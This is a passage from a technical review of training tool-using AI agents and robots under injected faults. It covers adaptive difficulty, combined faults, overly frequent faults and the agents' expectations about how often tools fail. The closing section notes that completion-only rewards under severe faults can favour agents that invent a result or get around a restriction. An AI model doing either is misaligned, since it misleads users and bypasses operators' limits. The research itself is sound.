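The gap can also be misleading when faults are rare. At a fault rate of 0.05, about 19% of rollouts on the four-call water-bottle errand contain a fault. An agent that succeeds in 25% of clean rollouts and fails whenever a fault occurs has a gap of 0.25 × 0.19, or just under 0.05, so it passes without ever having succeeded in a rollout with a fault. Counting only the rollouts in which a fault occurred fixes this, as it does for ADR.

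A gap can also shrink because the agent has become worse on clean tasks. A fixed minimum for clean success detects this only after a large drop, so the program should also compare clean success with its earlier level.

### An earlier and much larger model

Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, used this approach before NoisyAgent. Its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 560 billion parameters, of which about 27 billion are active at a time. The researchers also measured robustness as the gap in performance between perfect and imperfect versions of the same task. They began with mild noise and made it harder and more varied as the model adapted, but they don't give the threshold for these increases. The noise again included both confusing users and tools that failed, answered inconsistently or returned partial results, and the researchers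 kept every task solvable.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench (delivery, in-store and travel services) | 10.0% | 28.6% | 29.3% |
| VitaBench with noise | 6.3% | 13.3% | 20.5% |
| τ²-bench (shop, airline and telecom support) | 78.8% | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| τ²-bench with noise | 58.8% | 62.2% | 67.1% |

As in NoisyAgent, the gains were large under noise and small without it. Training without noise raised the clean τ²-bench score by 8.3 points but the noisy score by only 3.4, so the improvement carried over poorly to unreliable conditions. It is useful to see this in such a large model, since a method that helps an 8B model may add nothing to one that already recovers well.

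Meituan did not compare gradually increasing noise with noise of fixed difficulty, so the table measures the benefit of adding noise, not of increasing it gradually. The table is also not independent support for NoisyAgent, because eight of the twelve people who wrote that paper list Meituan as an affiliation and contributed to LongCat. LongCat's researchers also made the noisy versions of both tests with their own noise-injection program. Overlapping groups of people therefore designed the training noise, the gate and the tests, and no outside team has yet reproduced the gains.

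### Puzzles that get harder

RLVE, from November 2025, is a better test of adaptive difficulty, though it trains models on reasoning problems and not on tool faults. Zeng and colleagues add a harder level of a puzzle once the model gets 90% right at the current top level. They check this after about 128 attempts, 16 on each of eight problems. They use at most four levels at a time, so they drop level 0 when they add level 4.

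The experiments compared this rule with three fixed ranges, training a 7B model separately on sorting lists and multiplying numbers. With levels 0 and 1 only, the model soon solved every problem, so all rollouts in a group earned the same reward and learning stopped. With levels 0 to 100, most problems were too hard, and few groups had mixed results. Levels 0 to 20 were a stronger baseline because the test problems came from almost exactly that range. The adaptive rule still did about as well or better, without advance knowledge of the test.

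The adaptive rule's advantage was clearer when four models each trained on 256 kinds of puzzle at once. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered every level the adaptive rule had reached on any puzzle, but the models trained on that range did consistently worse on kinds of puzzle they had never seen.

This is the best argument for tying difficulty to performance when a model has many things to learn. A single timetable can't suit both a puzzle that the model masters in a few steps and one that it never masters. Tool faults may differ just as much. An agent might learn within hours to wait out a rate limit but need weeks to learn to doubt a plausible but wrong price, so each kind of fault would need its own performance threshold. However, Zeng and colleagues compared their rule only with fixed ranges. A timetable for each puzzle, based on an earlier run, might have worked as well.

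RLVE's headline result is impressive but is weaker evidence about adaptivity. Zeng and colleagues took a 1.5B model that had stopped improving on a large fixed dataset and trained it on all 400 of their puzzle types. Its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points. More training on the old dataset raised the score by 0.49 points and used over three times the computing time. But the model had already trained on the old dataset, so much of the difference could come from the puzzles being new to it.

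Models trained on 256 puzzle types also did better on unseen types than models trained on 16, four or one, even though a single type can supply unlimited problems. If the same holds for tool faults, designers would gain more from adding new kinds of fault than from making one kind increasingly severe, which is all that ADR does by itself.

RLVE drops the easiest levels as training proceeds, which would probably do harm if designers copied it for tool faults. Dropping them is safe for RLVE's puzzles because the harder levels include the easier ones. With tool faults, the easiest level is the clean rollout, so a window that moved upward would eventually remove clean rollouts altogether, and NoisyAgent did worst without them.

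### Interruptions on a desktop

*ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, June 2026) reports a less encouraging result for agents that operate desktop programs by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. It added interruptions to OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. A notification might appear, a dialog box might cover the screen, or another window might take the focus, as if a second person were using the computer. The agent can see these interruptions and recover by dismissing a window or waiting, so they resemble explicit, transient tool faults, though they aren't tool faults in the strict sense.

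The new test, OSWorld-Noisy, draws on 153 small programs that create interruptions. The researchers reserved 24 of them for testing, so the agent faced interruptions it had not seen in training. NoisyAgent's test did not separate training interruptions from test interruptions in this way.

During training, the number of interruptions depended on how often the agent had recently succeeded at the task:

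| Recent success rate | Interruptions per rollout |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 0 |
| 10% to 25% | 1 |
| 25% to 50% | 1 to 3 |
| 50% or more | 3 to 5 |

This is a performance gate for each task. Unlike NoisyAgent, it has a performance floor, so tasks the agent rarely completes stay free of interruptions. It also reduces the number of interruptions if the agent starts to fail.

Zhou and colleagues trained a 7B model with two methods, each with and without interruptions. ARPO is a form of GRPO that also replays earlier successes. ENVS, their own method, tries different actions on many virtual computers and trains the model to imitate the attempts that succeed. Each test had 300 tasks, and the noisy version added one interruption to each task. They counted a task as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

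| Training | Clean test | Noisy test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 20.3% |
| ARPO, clean | 26.7% | 23.7% |
| ARPO, with interruptions | 22.3% | 21.7% |
| ENVS, clean | 30.3% | 28.3% |
| ENVS, with interruptions | 29.0% | 29.0% |

Reinforcement learning with interruptions scored 21.7% on the noisy test, two points below the same method without them. On the clean test, interruptions erased the whole gain from training, and the model scored just below the untrained one. Interruptions did not cause this loss with ENVS, but they raised its noisy score by only two tasks out of 300.

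The ARPO results also show why the gap between clean and noisy scores is a poor measure by itself. The agent trained with interruptions solved only two fewer tasks on the noisy test than on the clean one, while the agent trained without them solved nine fewer. By that measure the first agent was much more robust, but it solved fewer tasks than the second on both tests.

### Why did interruptions not help?

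The two-point deficit on the noisy test, or six tasks, may be due to chance, since Zhou and colleagues did not repeat training with different random seeds for every method. The 13-task deficit on the clean test is harder to attribute to chance. On the noisy test, the model from the noisy ARPO run solved three fewer of the 86 tasks used in its training than the untrained model did, and seven more of the other 214.

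The untrained model also had little to gain from learning to recover. One interruption made it fail only seven more tasks, so even perfect recovery would have raised its score by about two points. Clean training improved general skill by more than that. In AgentNoiseBench, by contrast, noise removed roughly a quarter of the untrained models' successes, so practice with faults had far more room to help.

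Training may have included too many interruptions. An agent that succeeded half the time faced three to five interruptions within a limit of 15 steps, while the test had only one. If each takes a step to dismiss, interruptions can use up a third of the agent's steps. The increase is also abrupt for a gradual method, since a task can go from one interruption to five when its success rate passes 50%. Even a modest fault rate can slow learning, as a fixed rate of 10% did in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026).

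Scoring by the best of eight attempts might hide some benefit, because an agent that completes a task once gets the same credit as one that completes it every time. Practice with interruptions could have made the agent more reliable on tasks it already solved occasionally, and this score would not show it. But this cannot explain why the agent stopped solving other tasks.

The lack of clean rollouts within each group is the explanation that best fits NoisyAgent's results. In the ARPO runs, all the rollouts of a task shared the same interruptions. This made the comparison within a group fair, as NoisyAgent's separate advantages do, but the agent got no clean practice on any task it could complete at least 10% of the time. Only the hardest tasks stayed clean, and those offer few successes to learn from. When Zhou and colleagues collected data for ENVS, they interrupted some attempts and left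 others alone, and the harm disappeared. But ENVS also replaces trial and error with imitation of successful attempts, so the mixture may not be the reason. Repeating the ARPO run with interruptions in only half of each group would test the explanation directly.

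## What happens when several faults widen at once?

An agent that can handle each fault separately may fail when several occur together, because the faults use up the same limited time and retries. ADR can miss this problem. It draws each parameter independently from its own range, so two parameters define a rectangle of training conditions and more define a box. The gate tests the sides of the box, but the hardest conditions are usually in a corner, where several parameters are near their maximum. Few experiments have deliberately combined tool faults, and the most detailed evidence on combinations comes from a four-legged robot.

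### Two manageable edges and a bad corner

Suppose an agent must make 30 tool calls in sequence within 600 seconds and can retry each failed call up to three times. Each attempt fails independently with probability p, and failed attempts take as long as successful ones. The agent itself makes no mistakes.

A call fails for good only if the first attempt and all r retries fail, which has probability p^(r+1). If time is not a problem, the chance that all n calls succeed is therefore

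(1 − p^(r+1))^n

With p = 0.3, r = 3 and n = 30, this is (1 − 0.0081)^30, or about 78%.

To find the time needed, count the attempts. The agent always makes a first attempt, makes a second with probability p, a third with probability p² and a fourth with probability p³. The expected number of attempts per call is

1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 = 1.417

This comes to about 42.5 attempts for 30 calls, or 213 seconds if each attempt takes 5 seconds. The time limit never matters here, since even the maximum of 120 attempts would take 600 seconds.

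Now suppose the tools are slow but never fail. At 15 seconds per attempt, 30 calls take 450 seconds and the agent always finishes. If the tools are both slow and faulty, 42.5 attempts at 15 seconds each take about 638 seconds, which is over the limit.

| Fault rate | Seconds per attempt | Average time needed | Success within 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 213 s | 78% |
| 0 | 15 | 450 s | 100% |
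| 0.3 | 15 | 638 s | 30% |

The agent still succeeds in 30% of rollouts in the corner because some rollouts have fewer faults than average. When each attempt takes 15 seconds, the agent has time for 40 attempts, so it can finish despite ten failures. Slightly slower tools make success in the corner practically impossible. At 20 seconds per attempt, a rollout without faults takes exactly 600 seconds, so the agent still finishes in time. But at a fault rate of 0.3, it finishes only if all 30 first attempts succeed, which happens about once in 44,000 rollouts.

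More training can't raise these figures if the task needs all 30 calls in sequence, because the agent already retries whenever it can. GRPO would still update the agent on rollouts from the 30% corner, since most groups would contain both successes and failures. But only luck separates the successes from the failures, so the agent has nothing to learn from the difference.

### What the boundary tests miss

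OpenAI's boundary tests fix only one parameter at its limit, so their average score mixes easy and hard combinations. Suppose the fault rate ranges from 0 to 0.3 and the time per attempt from 5 to 15 seconds. When the fault rate is fixed at 0.3 and the time per attempt is random, the agent succeeds in 72% of tests. Its success rate drops below half only when attempts take more than about 14 seconds, which happens in a tenth of these tests. When the time per attempt is fixed at 15 seconds and the fault rate is random, the agent succeeds in 83% of tests.

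With the earlier thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5, and ignoring sampling noise, the gate would leave the fault rate unchanged and make the tools even slower, even though the agent already fails 70% of rollouts in the corner.

A problem that appears only when several parameters are near the ends of their ranges at once is harder to find the more parameters it involves. If it requires two particular parameters to both be in the top tenth of their ranges, those conditions will occur in 1% of ordinary rollouts and 10% of the boundary tests for either parameter, so a buffer of 32 boundary tests would contain about three such rollouts. If it requires three parameters, the buffer will usually contain none.

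Even the ordinary boundary tests take a lot of running time. Testing eight fault settings only at their upper boundaries, with 32 rollouts per setting, takes 256 rollouts per round. At 213 seconds each, that is about 15 hours, although the rollouts can run in parallel. The standard error of each average would still be about 0.07 at a success rate of 80%. Testing every pair of upper boundaries would take another 896 rollouts, because eight settings form 28 pairs. Testing every combination in which each setting is at either zero or its maximum would take 8,192 rollouts.

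### Few experiments combine tool faults

Most experiments inject one fault at a time, which makes the cause of a failure easier to identify. Kaynar and colleagues ran each task once without faults and once with each fault type that suited it. Kraishan's faults fired once per trial. In AgentRobustBench, Zhou and colleagues tested 22 kinds of change separately, and their runtime errors always affected the first tool call. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes ToolMaze, a benchmark that crosses explicit and silent faults with transient and permanent ones. ToolMaze therefore covers four kinds of fault, but it doesn't test pairs of faults.

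Other designs allow several faults in a run but do not isolate the effect of combining them. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* applies one overall rate to seven kinds of fault at every step. At a rate of 0.3, a five-step task has a 47% chance of at least two faults, but raising the rate changes both the number of faults and their combinations. Iannillo and colleagues drew faults from 18 combinations of fault and persistence. Over 90% of the draws were permanent faults, which repeat on every later matching call, so most runs contained a single, repeated fault.

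Their results offer weak evidence of the time problem. The larger of their two models failed to complete 20 of its 225 runs with faults, running out of time in 18 of them. It also wrote longer outputs and met more faults per run than the smaller model, which completed all but ten. But one of the injected faults made a tool hang forever, which alone could have used up the 3,000-second limit.

Gupta combined tool faults with reworded requests. Success fell from 96.9% with neither to 84.0% with both, but only one of the two was a tool fault. Gupta also tested a mixture of fault types, and agents passed 96.25% of those episodes, compared with 98.75% when every fault was a timeout, 97.5% when every fault was a partial response and 93.75% when every fault was a rate limit. Gupta suggests that variety may help agents adapt, because they did better with the mixture than with rate limits alone. A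 simpler explanation is that the mixture divided one total fault rate among several types, so its score was close to the average of the separate scores.

The best evidence on combined disturbances in language-model agents comes from *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026), which tested seven models on tasks with a single tool call. It tested five pairs, drawn from 14 kinds of disturbance, at medium and heavy strength. The table compares average success under each disturbance alone and under both together. The figures for the stronger disturbance in each pair are derived from the published averages. The "if independent" column multiplies the averages for the two disturbances alone to give a rough estimate of success if neither made the other worse.

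| Strength | Harder part alone | Easier part alone | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 62.1% | 88.7% | 55% | 44.8% |
| Heavy | 29.2% | 72.2% | 21% | 20.0% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that an agent's lower score on two separate faults doesn't predict how it handles both together. That is correct, but the combined score would fall below the lower one even if the faults didn't interact. A better test of interaction is to compare the combined score with the score expected if the faults acted independently. At medium strength, agents scored about ten points below that expectation, while at heavy strength there was almost no difference. The largest losses came when agents received several competing results and either the tools were easy to mistake for one another or the request contradicted itself.

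None of the five pairs combined two tool faults. One paired a vague tool description with a distracting request, and the other four added a single tool fault to a confusing request or tool list. Zheng and colleagues left out many combinations of a corrupted result and a runtime error, because the error may replace the result meant to be corrupted. They also left out pairs on which the models scored close to zero, so the averages exclude some of the hardest combinations. Each task involves only one call, so delays and retries can't add up as they do in the 30-call example.

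*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) offers a cleaner method, so far used only on simulated robots. It runs the same tasks under each of six changes separately and under all six together. This identifies emergent failures, in which a robot passes every separate test but fails the combined one, as well as the opposite cases, so the two can't cancel out in an average. The method would work just as well for timeouts and slow tools, though the combined test doesn't show which changes caused a failure.

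### Widening one group at a time

Robots can fail far more often when changes combine. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, success rates fell from between 69.6% and 99.2% with changes applied separately to between 9.2% and 12.9% with changes combined.

HORIZON, a June 2026 method from Bai and colleagues, handles combinations of physical conditions during a four-legged robot's training by widening one group of conditions at a time. The seven groups are motor strength, mass, pushes, ground contact, inertia, center of mass and starting position. While one group widens, the other six stay at ranges the robot has already mastered, so if the robot starts to fall, the new range is the likely cause.

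Bai and colleagues call a condition recoverable if the current policy can learn to correct any failures it has there. They accept a wider range only if rollouts last at least 85% of their full length and the robot follows its speed commands closely enough. Tracking error and reward on the last mastered range may each worsen by at most 5%.

After the robot fails and the program restores the last successful policy, the program can try a point 40% of the way from the mastered limit to the failed one. A robot that copes with pushes of 1 meter per second and fails at 2 would next face 1.4. The robot failed on one range of motor strength at about 4,500 training iterations, but it mastered a much wider range after some intermediate steps. By the end, HORIZON had covered 46.3% of the permitted range for motor strength, compared with 4.1% for ordinary randomization. Training on the widest ranges from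 the start failed, and so did widening the ranges without restoring earlier policies.

Bai and colleagues trained policies on pairs of groups to find out which combine well. Motor strength and center of mass worked well together, reaching 68.0% success on the combined test. Pairing pushes with center of mass improved performance on the separate tests and extended the mastered ranges, but some other pairs made the robot perform worse. They chose motor strength, mass, pushes and center of mass as the core groups. They compared training on these four with training on all seven, using five training runs of each and test conditions beyond realistic limits.

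| Test condition | Trained on core four | Trained on all seven |
|---|---|---|
| Motor strength | 69.3% | 63.4% |
| Mass | 92.1% | 87.3% |
| Pushes | 68.0% | 62.9% |
| Center of mass | 71.1% | 69.0% |
| Starting position | 92.0% | 99.0% |
| Ground contact | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Inertia | 91.0% | 97.8% |
| All seven together | 36.8% | 28.1% |

When all seven groups changed together, the core policy, trained on four groups, did better than the policy trained on all seven, and the difference is large compared with the variation between training runs. Bai and colleagues explain that the extra groups took training time away from hard combinations and used it on conditions that were already easy. If so, the disadvantage might shrink with longer training. Multiplying the seven separate success rates gives about 23% for the policy trained on all groups and 24% for the core policy. Both policies did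 better than that on the combined test, so their low scores there can be explained without any special interaction between the groups.

The core's advantage does not hold for every combination. Bai and colleagues had chosen the four groups using tests from the same family, so they ran ten more combinations as a check. The core policy won seven, including all four that contained every core group. On the other six, each policy won three, and the average difference was close to zero. For tool faults, this suggests choosing the training faults based on the expected combinations, since no small set is likely to be best for all of them.

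The experiments also don't show how much the one-at-a-time rule contributed, because no comparison changed only that rule while keeping the tests and the return to earlier policies the same.

### Four ways to handle the corners

Widening one fault at a time makes failures easier to explain, but it doesn't by itself reveal poor performance when several faults are severe together. In the 30-call example, a program could first widen the fault rate to 0.3 and then the time per attempt to 15 seconds. The tests at 15 seconds would still draw fault rates from the whole range, so they would show the same 83% success.

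A shared fault budget avoids the corner by limiting the total difficulty of a rollout. In the example, designers could require the expected time to stay below 480 seconds. Attempts could then take up to 16 seconds when no call fails, but only 11.3 seconds at a fault rate of 0.3. The agent still succeeds about 78% of the time there, almost as often as it would without the time limit. The budget needs no extra test rollouts, but it needs a common unit. Seconds work for timeouts and delays, but a stale price can't be converted into seconds. A budget may also exclude conditions that are common in practice, because an overloaded service is often both slow and unreliable.

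Designers who expect such combinations of faults could use outage records to estimate a joint distribution, which sets how often faults occur together in training. But combinations that are rare in the records will also be rare in training unless designers add more.

Testing faults in pairs finds some harmful combinations directly, and software testers reduce the number of tests by covering several pairs in each one. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which 9 of 34 valid test cases cover every pair of values. Eight faults that are either on or off need only six combinations, one with no faults and five with about five faults each. At 32 rollouts per combination, this takes 192 rollouts, compared with 896 for testing each of the 28 pairs separately. But an agent that faces five faults at once may fail almost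 every time, and the tests would not show which pair was responsible. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), a robot benchmark, instead screens combinations in stages and keeps those that harm all of its reference models for the full evaluation.

For a small number of fault settings, the simplest addition to ADR would be to test the corner, where every setting is at its maximum. With eight settings, 32 rollouts there would add only an eighth to the number of rollouts in a round. Under the same conditions, designers could also run a script that makes the correct calls and retries every failure. If the script also fails, they should narrow the range or extend the time limit. If the script succeeds and the agent fails, the agent could still learn something from the corner.

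## Can training include too many faults?

Training can include too many faults, though the harmful amount depends on the agent and the kind of fault. When faults are common, an agent may succeed too rarely to learn. It may also become so cautious that it does worse when tools work, or come to expect faults that seldom happen. The best evidence from language-model agents is for the problem of too few successes. Most evidence of excessive caution comes from robots, and the idea that agents will come to expect rare faults is still a prediction.

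### Too few successes to learn from

The most direct test is in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, from March 2026. The researchers trained a 3B model on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency with six search tools. A trip plan succeeds only if it meets the customer's budget and preferences and avoids common-sense errors, such as visiting the same restaurant twice. During training, each tool call had a fixed chance of returning an error message instead of a result. The researchers varied this chance from 0 to 10% across runs, then tested each model with tools that always worked.

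Success stayed roughly level at fault rates up to 5%. At 10%, the model learned more slowly and less steadily, and its final scores were lower on every measure.

Successful example plans took about nine tool calls. At that length, a fault rate of 5% per call would put at least one fault in about 37% of rollouts, and a rate of 10% would put one in about 61%. Before reinforcement learning, the model succeeded on 12% of tasks. If it failed whenever a fault occurred, and all tasks were equally hard, the share of eight-rollout groups with no successes would rise from 35% without faults to 53% at the 5% rate and 68% at the 10% rate. The model could still learn from these groups, because plans that met only part of the standard earned some reward.

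But an agent that retried failed calls would have needed few extra attempts. At a fault rate of 10%, nine successful calls take ten attempts on average, and the limit was 60. The model probably often failed to retry, perhaps partly because the error message said the tool was "not available", which makes a temporary fault sound permanent. A message that suggested trying again might have let the model tolerate a higher fault rate.

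The 5% figure isn't a general limit, because the experiment covered only one model size and one kind of fault. The final test had no faults, so it can't show whether training at 5% made the model better at handling them.

Another experiment in the same paper supports the idea that too many faults harm training by making successes scarce. With no faults, a 3B model trained only on hard trips succeeded on 25.9% of the test, compared with 45.3% after training only on easy trips and 49.9% after a mixture. Training under impossible conditions also wastes practice. Mozifian and colleagues found that their simulated robots did better with LSDR, which learns to avoid such conditions, than with a fixed wide range, even when the test included the impossible conditions.

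### How did another agent train with 40% of its calls disturbed?

In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen and colleagues trained a 4B model with a 40% chance of disturbing each tool call, and its score without disturbances did not measurably fall. Several features of the training made it possible for the model to keep succeeding at some tasks despite the disturbances.

The model started out much more capable than the TravelPlanner model. It completed 64% of its shop tasks when there were no faults and 20% under heavy faults, which was still higher than the TravelPlanner model's rate without faults. In addition, half of the 16 rollouts in each group had no faults.

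The program capped random faults at five per rollout and two in a row on the same tool. In the first two phases of training, the per-rollout cap was two, so faults could affect at most a sixth of the calls in a rollout with 12 tool calls, whatever the nominal fault rate. Calls that returned an explicit error had never run, so retrying them could not repeat an action.

The model's memory also contained hints about alternative tools and retrying. These hints raised the untrained model's success rate under faults from 20.1% to 36.9%. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) likewise reports that briefly explaining what was wrong with the tools turned most failures into successes.

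A penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Without it, training collapsed within 30 iterations as the model kept repeating the same calls. The TravelPlanner runs had no such penalty.

Chen and colleagues didn't remove the caps or the hints separately during training, so it is unclear which mattered more. But the nominal fault rate is evidently a poor measure of how hard training is. The agent's success rate under faults is a better measure, and ADR's performance gate already uses it. The gate should prevent the worst shortages of successes, but it doesn't detect needless caution in an agent that still succeeds.

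### Why a broad range can make an agent cautious

Suppose an agent can work in one of two ways. The quick way succeeds in every clean rollout and in 20% of faulty ones. In the careful way, the agent double-checks everything and sometimes runs out of steps, so it succeeds in 90% of rollouts of either kind. If half the training rollouts contain faults, the quick way succeeds 60% of the time on average, and training favors the careful way. But if only 2% of tasks in deployment contain faults, the quick way would succeed 98.4% of the time, more than eight percentage points above the careful way.

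*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained under very different physical conditions may choose actions that are safe in all of them, and so move conservatively even on the robot it was designed for.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) measured how accurately a humanoid followed commands for forward speed. The typical error was 0.20 meters per second after training on the researchers' chosen randomization ranges, 0.27 with wider ranges, and 0.35 with narrower ones, so less randomization isn't always better. The chosen ranges had an advantage because the researchers had adjusted them to balance robustness and accuracy.

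*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* shows how training on a wider range of environments can hurt performance even when training works perfectly. Chen and colleagues assume that there are M equally likely environments and that some policy scores at most C below the best policy for each one. The policy with the highest average reward then falls short by at most C on average, or M × C in total. In the worst case, the whole shortfall occurs in the real environment. With 20 environments and a C of one point, the policy could score 20 points below the best policy there.

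For continuous ranges, the main part of Chen and colleagues' upper bound on the loss is divided by the probability that training draws an environment close to the real one. Doubling the width of one range halves that probability and so doubles this part of the bound. Doubling ten independent ranges multiplies it by 1,024. The actual loss may be far smaller than the bound. But they also prove that for any policy there are sets of M environments in which the loss is at least proportional to the square root of M, so some loss from breadth is unavoidable in the worst case.

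A wide distribution doesn't have to hurt performance if designers choose it well. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. With a suitable distribution, the excess cost of domain randomization shrinks at the best possible rate as data about the system accumulate. Robust control, a more conservative way to handle uncertainty, can be too cautious but does better when data are scarce. By analogy, some extra caution makes sense for an agent that uses a new service with no failure data.

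It can be hard to tell caution from a failure to learn. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) compared two friction ranges for a simulated robot. Training on 0.5 to 1.5 produced the most robust policy, but training on the slightly narrower range of 0.1 to 0.9 produced a brittle one that did worse than a rival method even on the conditions it had trained on. An overcautious policy should at least do well on average across its own training range, so it is more likely that training failed to produce a good policy. In *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), ordinary randomization also did worse on a larger set of visual variations, while a version with an added regularization term did better. How much variation an agent can handle depends partly on the training method.

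### Have tool-using agents become too cautious?

There is little evidence so far that training can include too many faults. NoisyAgent scored lower on clean tasks when every training rollout was noisy, but not when at least half were clean. In AgentRobustBench, Zhou and colleagues found no measurable loss even without clean examples. Their model scored 64.3% on clean tasks after training only on altered examples, 65.8% after training on an even mix of altered and clean examples, and 63.8% after training only on clean ones. Each figure has a margin of error of 6.5 points, so the test could have missed a moderate loss. The altered examples also did not include runtime faults.

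An agent that checks everything twice may still finish the task, so a clean success rate can miss wasted effort. On clean shop tasks, NoisyAgent averaged 6.7 tool calls, compared with 7.4 after clean training, so it wasn't checking more often, but its messages were again about twice as long. In BENCH2ROBUST, the full system used 19% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) on clean tasks than the original model. The hints alone accounted for most of the increase, and the number of steps rose only from 11.9 to 12.3.

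### Expecting faults that rarely happen

Even an agent that handles faults well may misjudge how common they are. Suppose 80% of corrupted tool results look odd, but so do 5% of sound ones. An odd result is therefore 16 times as likely from a corrupted call as from a sound one. By Bayes' rule, an agent that expects a share p of calls to be corrupted should believe that an odd result is corrupted with probability

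0.8p ÷ [0.8p + 0.05(1 − p)]

If the agent expects 30% of results to be corrupted, the probability that this one is wrong is 0.24 ÷ 0.275, or 87%. If it expects 1%, the probability is 0.008 ÷ 0.0575, or 14%, so it thinks the same result is probably fine.

Suppose the true rate of corruption is 1%. Of 1,000 calls, ten are corrupted, and eight of those look odd. About 50 of the 990 sound results also look odd, so roughly 58 results look odd and 86% of them are false alarms. Suppose also that a check takes one unit of effort and always reveals and repairs a corruption. An agent should then check whenever the probability of corruption times the harm of missing it, measured in the same units, is greater than one.

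| Cost of a missed corruption | Agent expecting 30% checks | Agent expecting 1% checks | Extra cost of expecting 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | odd results (58) | nothing | 18 |
| 10 | odd results (58) | odd results (58) | 0 |
| 20 | every result (1,000) | odd results (58) | about 900 |

In the middle row, a wrong expectation does no harm because both agents make the same decision, but in the last row it causes a large loss. An agent that expects 30% corruption gives even a normal-looking result an 8% chance of being wrong, which justifies a check when a mistake carries a penalty of 20 units.

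Retrying an action can do more harm than checking whether it succeeded. If the agent repeated every action that returned an odd result, it would repeat about 50 successful actions per 1,000 calls, some of which might be payments. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that making agents check the outcome before retrying greatly reduced duplicate actions, mainly by preventing unnecessary retries.

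Training reinforces whichever response to an odd result succeeds most often at the training fault rate, so the agent should come to behave as if it expected that rate, even though it doesn't calculate these probabilities explicitly.

This is still a prediction, as no published experiment seems to have trained agents at different fault rates and then counted how often they distrusted sound results. *When Tools Lie* (2026) comes closest. It measures how often mathematical agents flag correct tool results as wrong, but it compares four agent designs instead of different fault rates in training. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) varied how readily a model accepted a tool's answer and found that accuracy fell with either too much trust or too little. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) showed that reinforcement learning can make an agent's stated confidence match its accuracy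 better, but that confidence is in the agent's own answers and doesn't measure how often it expects tools to fail.

The TravelPlanner researchers trained at several fault rates, but they reported scores and not needless checks. Counting the redundant calls in their fault-free tests would be a simple first test of the prediction. The number of calls stayed steady in NoisyAgent and BENCH2ROBUST, which is mild evidence against a large effect, at least when training includes many clean rollouts.

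Many agents currently trust their tools too much. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, planted plausible false answers in search results and found that 14 models repeated them 68% of the time on average. The models repeated them 56% of the time even on questions they could answer correctly without searching. Some extra suspicion might therefore help, although Kraishan's agents already raised false alarms in about a quarter of fault-free trials. In Yang and colleagues' tests, telling models to verify results made them repeat fewer false answers and largely preserved their accuracy when the results were correct.

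### Bringing expectations back to reality

Mixing in clean rollouts lowers the average fault rate, but not by enough. If half the rollouts are clean and the others have 30% corruption, the average is 15%, and an agent that relied on that average would estimate a 74% chance that an odd result is corrupted.

The mixture also lets the agent use earlier results as evidence of whether its tools are working. Each normal-looking result makes this more likely, because such results are more common in clean rollouts (95%) than in faulty ones (72.5%). After three normal results, the agent should estimate a 62% chance that an odd result is corrupted. After ten, the estimate should fall to about 24%. A four-call errand is therefore too short for the agent to learn much about its tools.

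After 20 normal results, the figure falls to 2%, well below the correct 14% for a service with 1% corruption. The agent has learned that tools are either perfect or very unreliable, so a long run of normal results makes it too trusting. Training across a continuous range of fault rates, as ADR does, would give it practice with tools in between.

Agents can also carry evidence from one task to the next. Because a tool's reliability can change over time, *RATED* (2026) treats tool choice as a contextual bandit problem, in which the agent learns from the success or failure of each tool it tries. In BENCH2ROBUST, Chen and colleagues updated the agent's reliability estimates after each task. When these estimates started out uninformative, updating them raised success under faults from 33.7% to 40.8%. But the updates relied on the benchmark's check of whether each task had succeeded. A live service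 may have no such check, so a wrong price given to a customer may never be detected.

Designers of tool-using agents could also finish training at fault rates measured in deployment. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes similar approaches in robotics. One method, SimOpt, adjusts the randomization until simulated rollouts match real ones. In work on a four-legged robot, researchers first improved their model of the motors and then randomized only what remained uncertain. Agent designers could take the rates of timeouts and other explicit faults from logs, and vary the rates of silent faults more widely because logs often miss them. The 40% rate in BENCH2ROBUST was a stress test, not an estimate of real failure rates.

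If faults are rare in deployment, the agent would seldom practice handling them during a final phase like this and might lose some of that skill. Designers could test for this by running separate rollouts with frequent faults and excluding those rollouts from the training updates.

The reward must also penalize needless checks. With a pass-or-fail reward, an agent that checks every result and still finishes scores as well as one that checks only when it should, so lowering the fault rate would do little to reduce its checking. BENCH2ROBUST's reward deducts 2% of the full score for each turn beyond the twelfth, so a fault that ruins the task can lower the score by up to 50 times as much as an extra turn. With those penalties, an agent in the Bayes example that expected 1% corruption would check every odd result and accept the rest.

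## What do agents learn to do under extreme faults?

Agents trained under severe faults learn mainly to retry more and give up less. They become only slightly better at choosing what to do next. There is little evidence that they learn when to stop, partly because training does not reward it. If the reward counts only completed tasks, severe faults can even favor agents that invent a result or get around a restriction.

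### Five responses to the same error

If the tool that modifies the water-bottle order returns an error, the agent can call it again, switch to another permitted tool, invent a result, exceed its permissions, or stop and report the problem honestly. The right choice depends on whether the task is still solvable and, if so, how.

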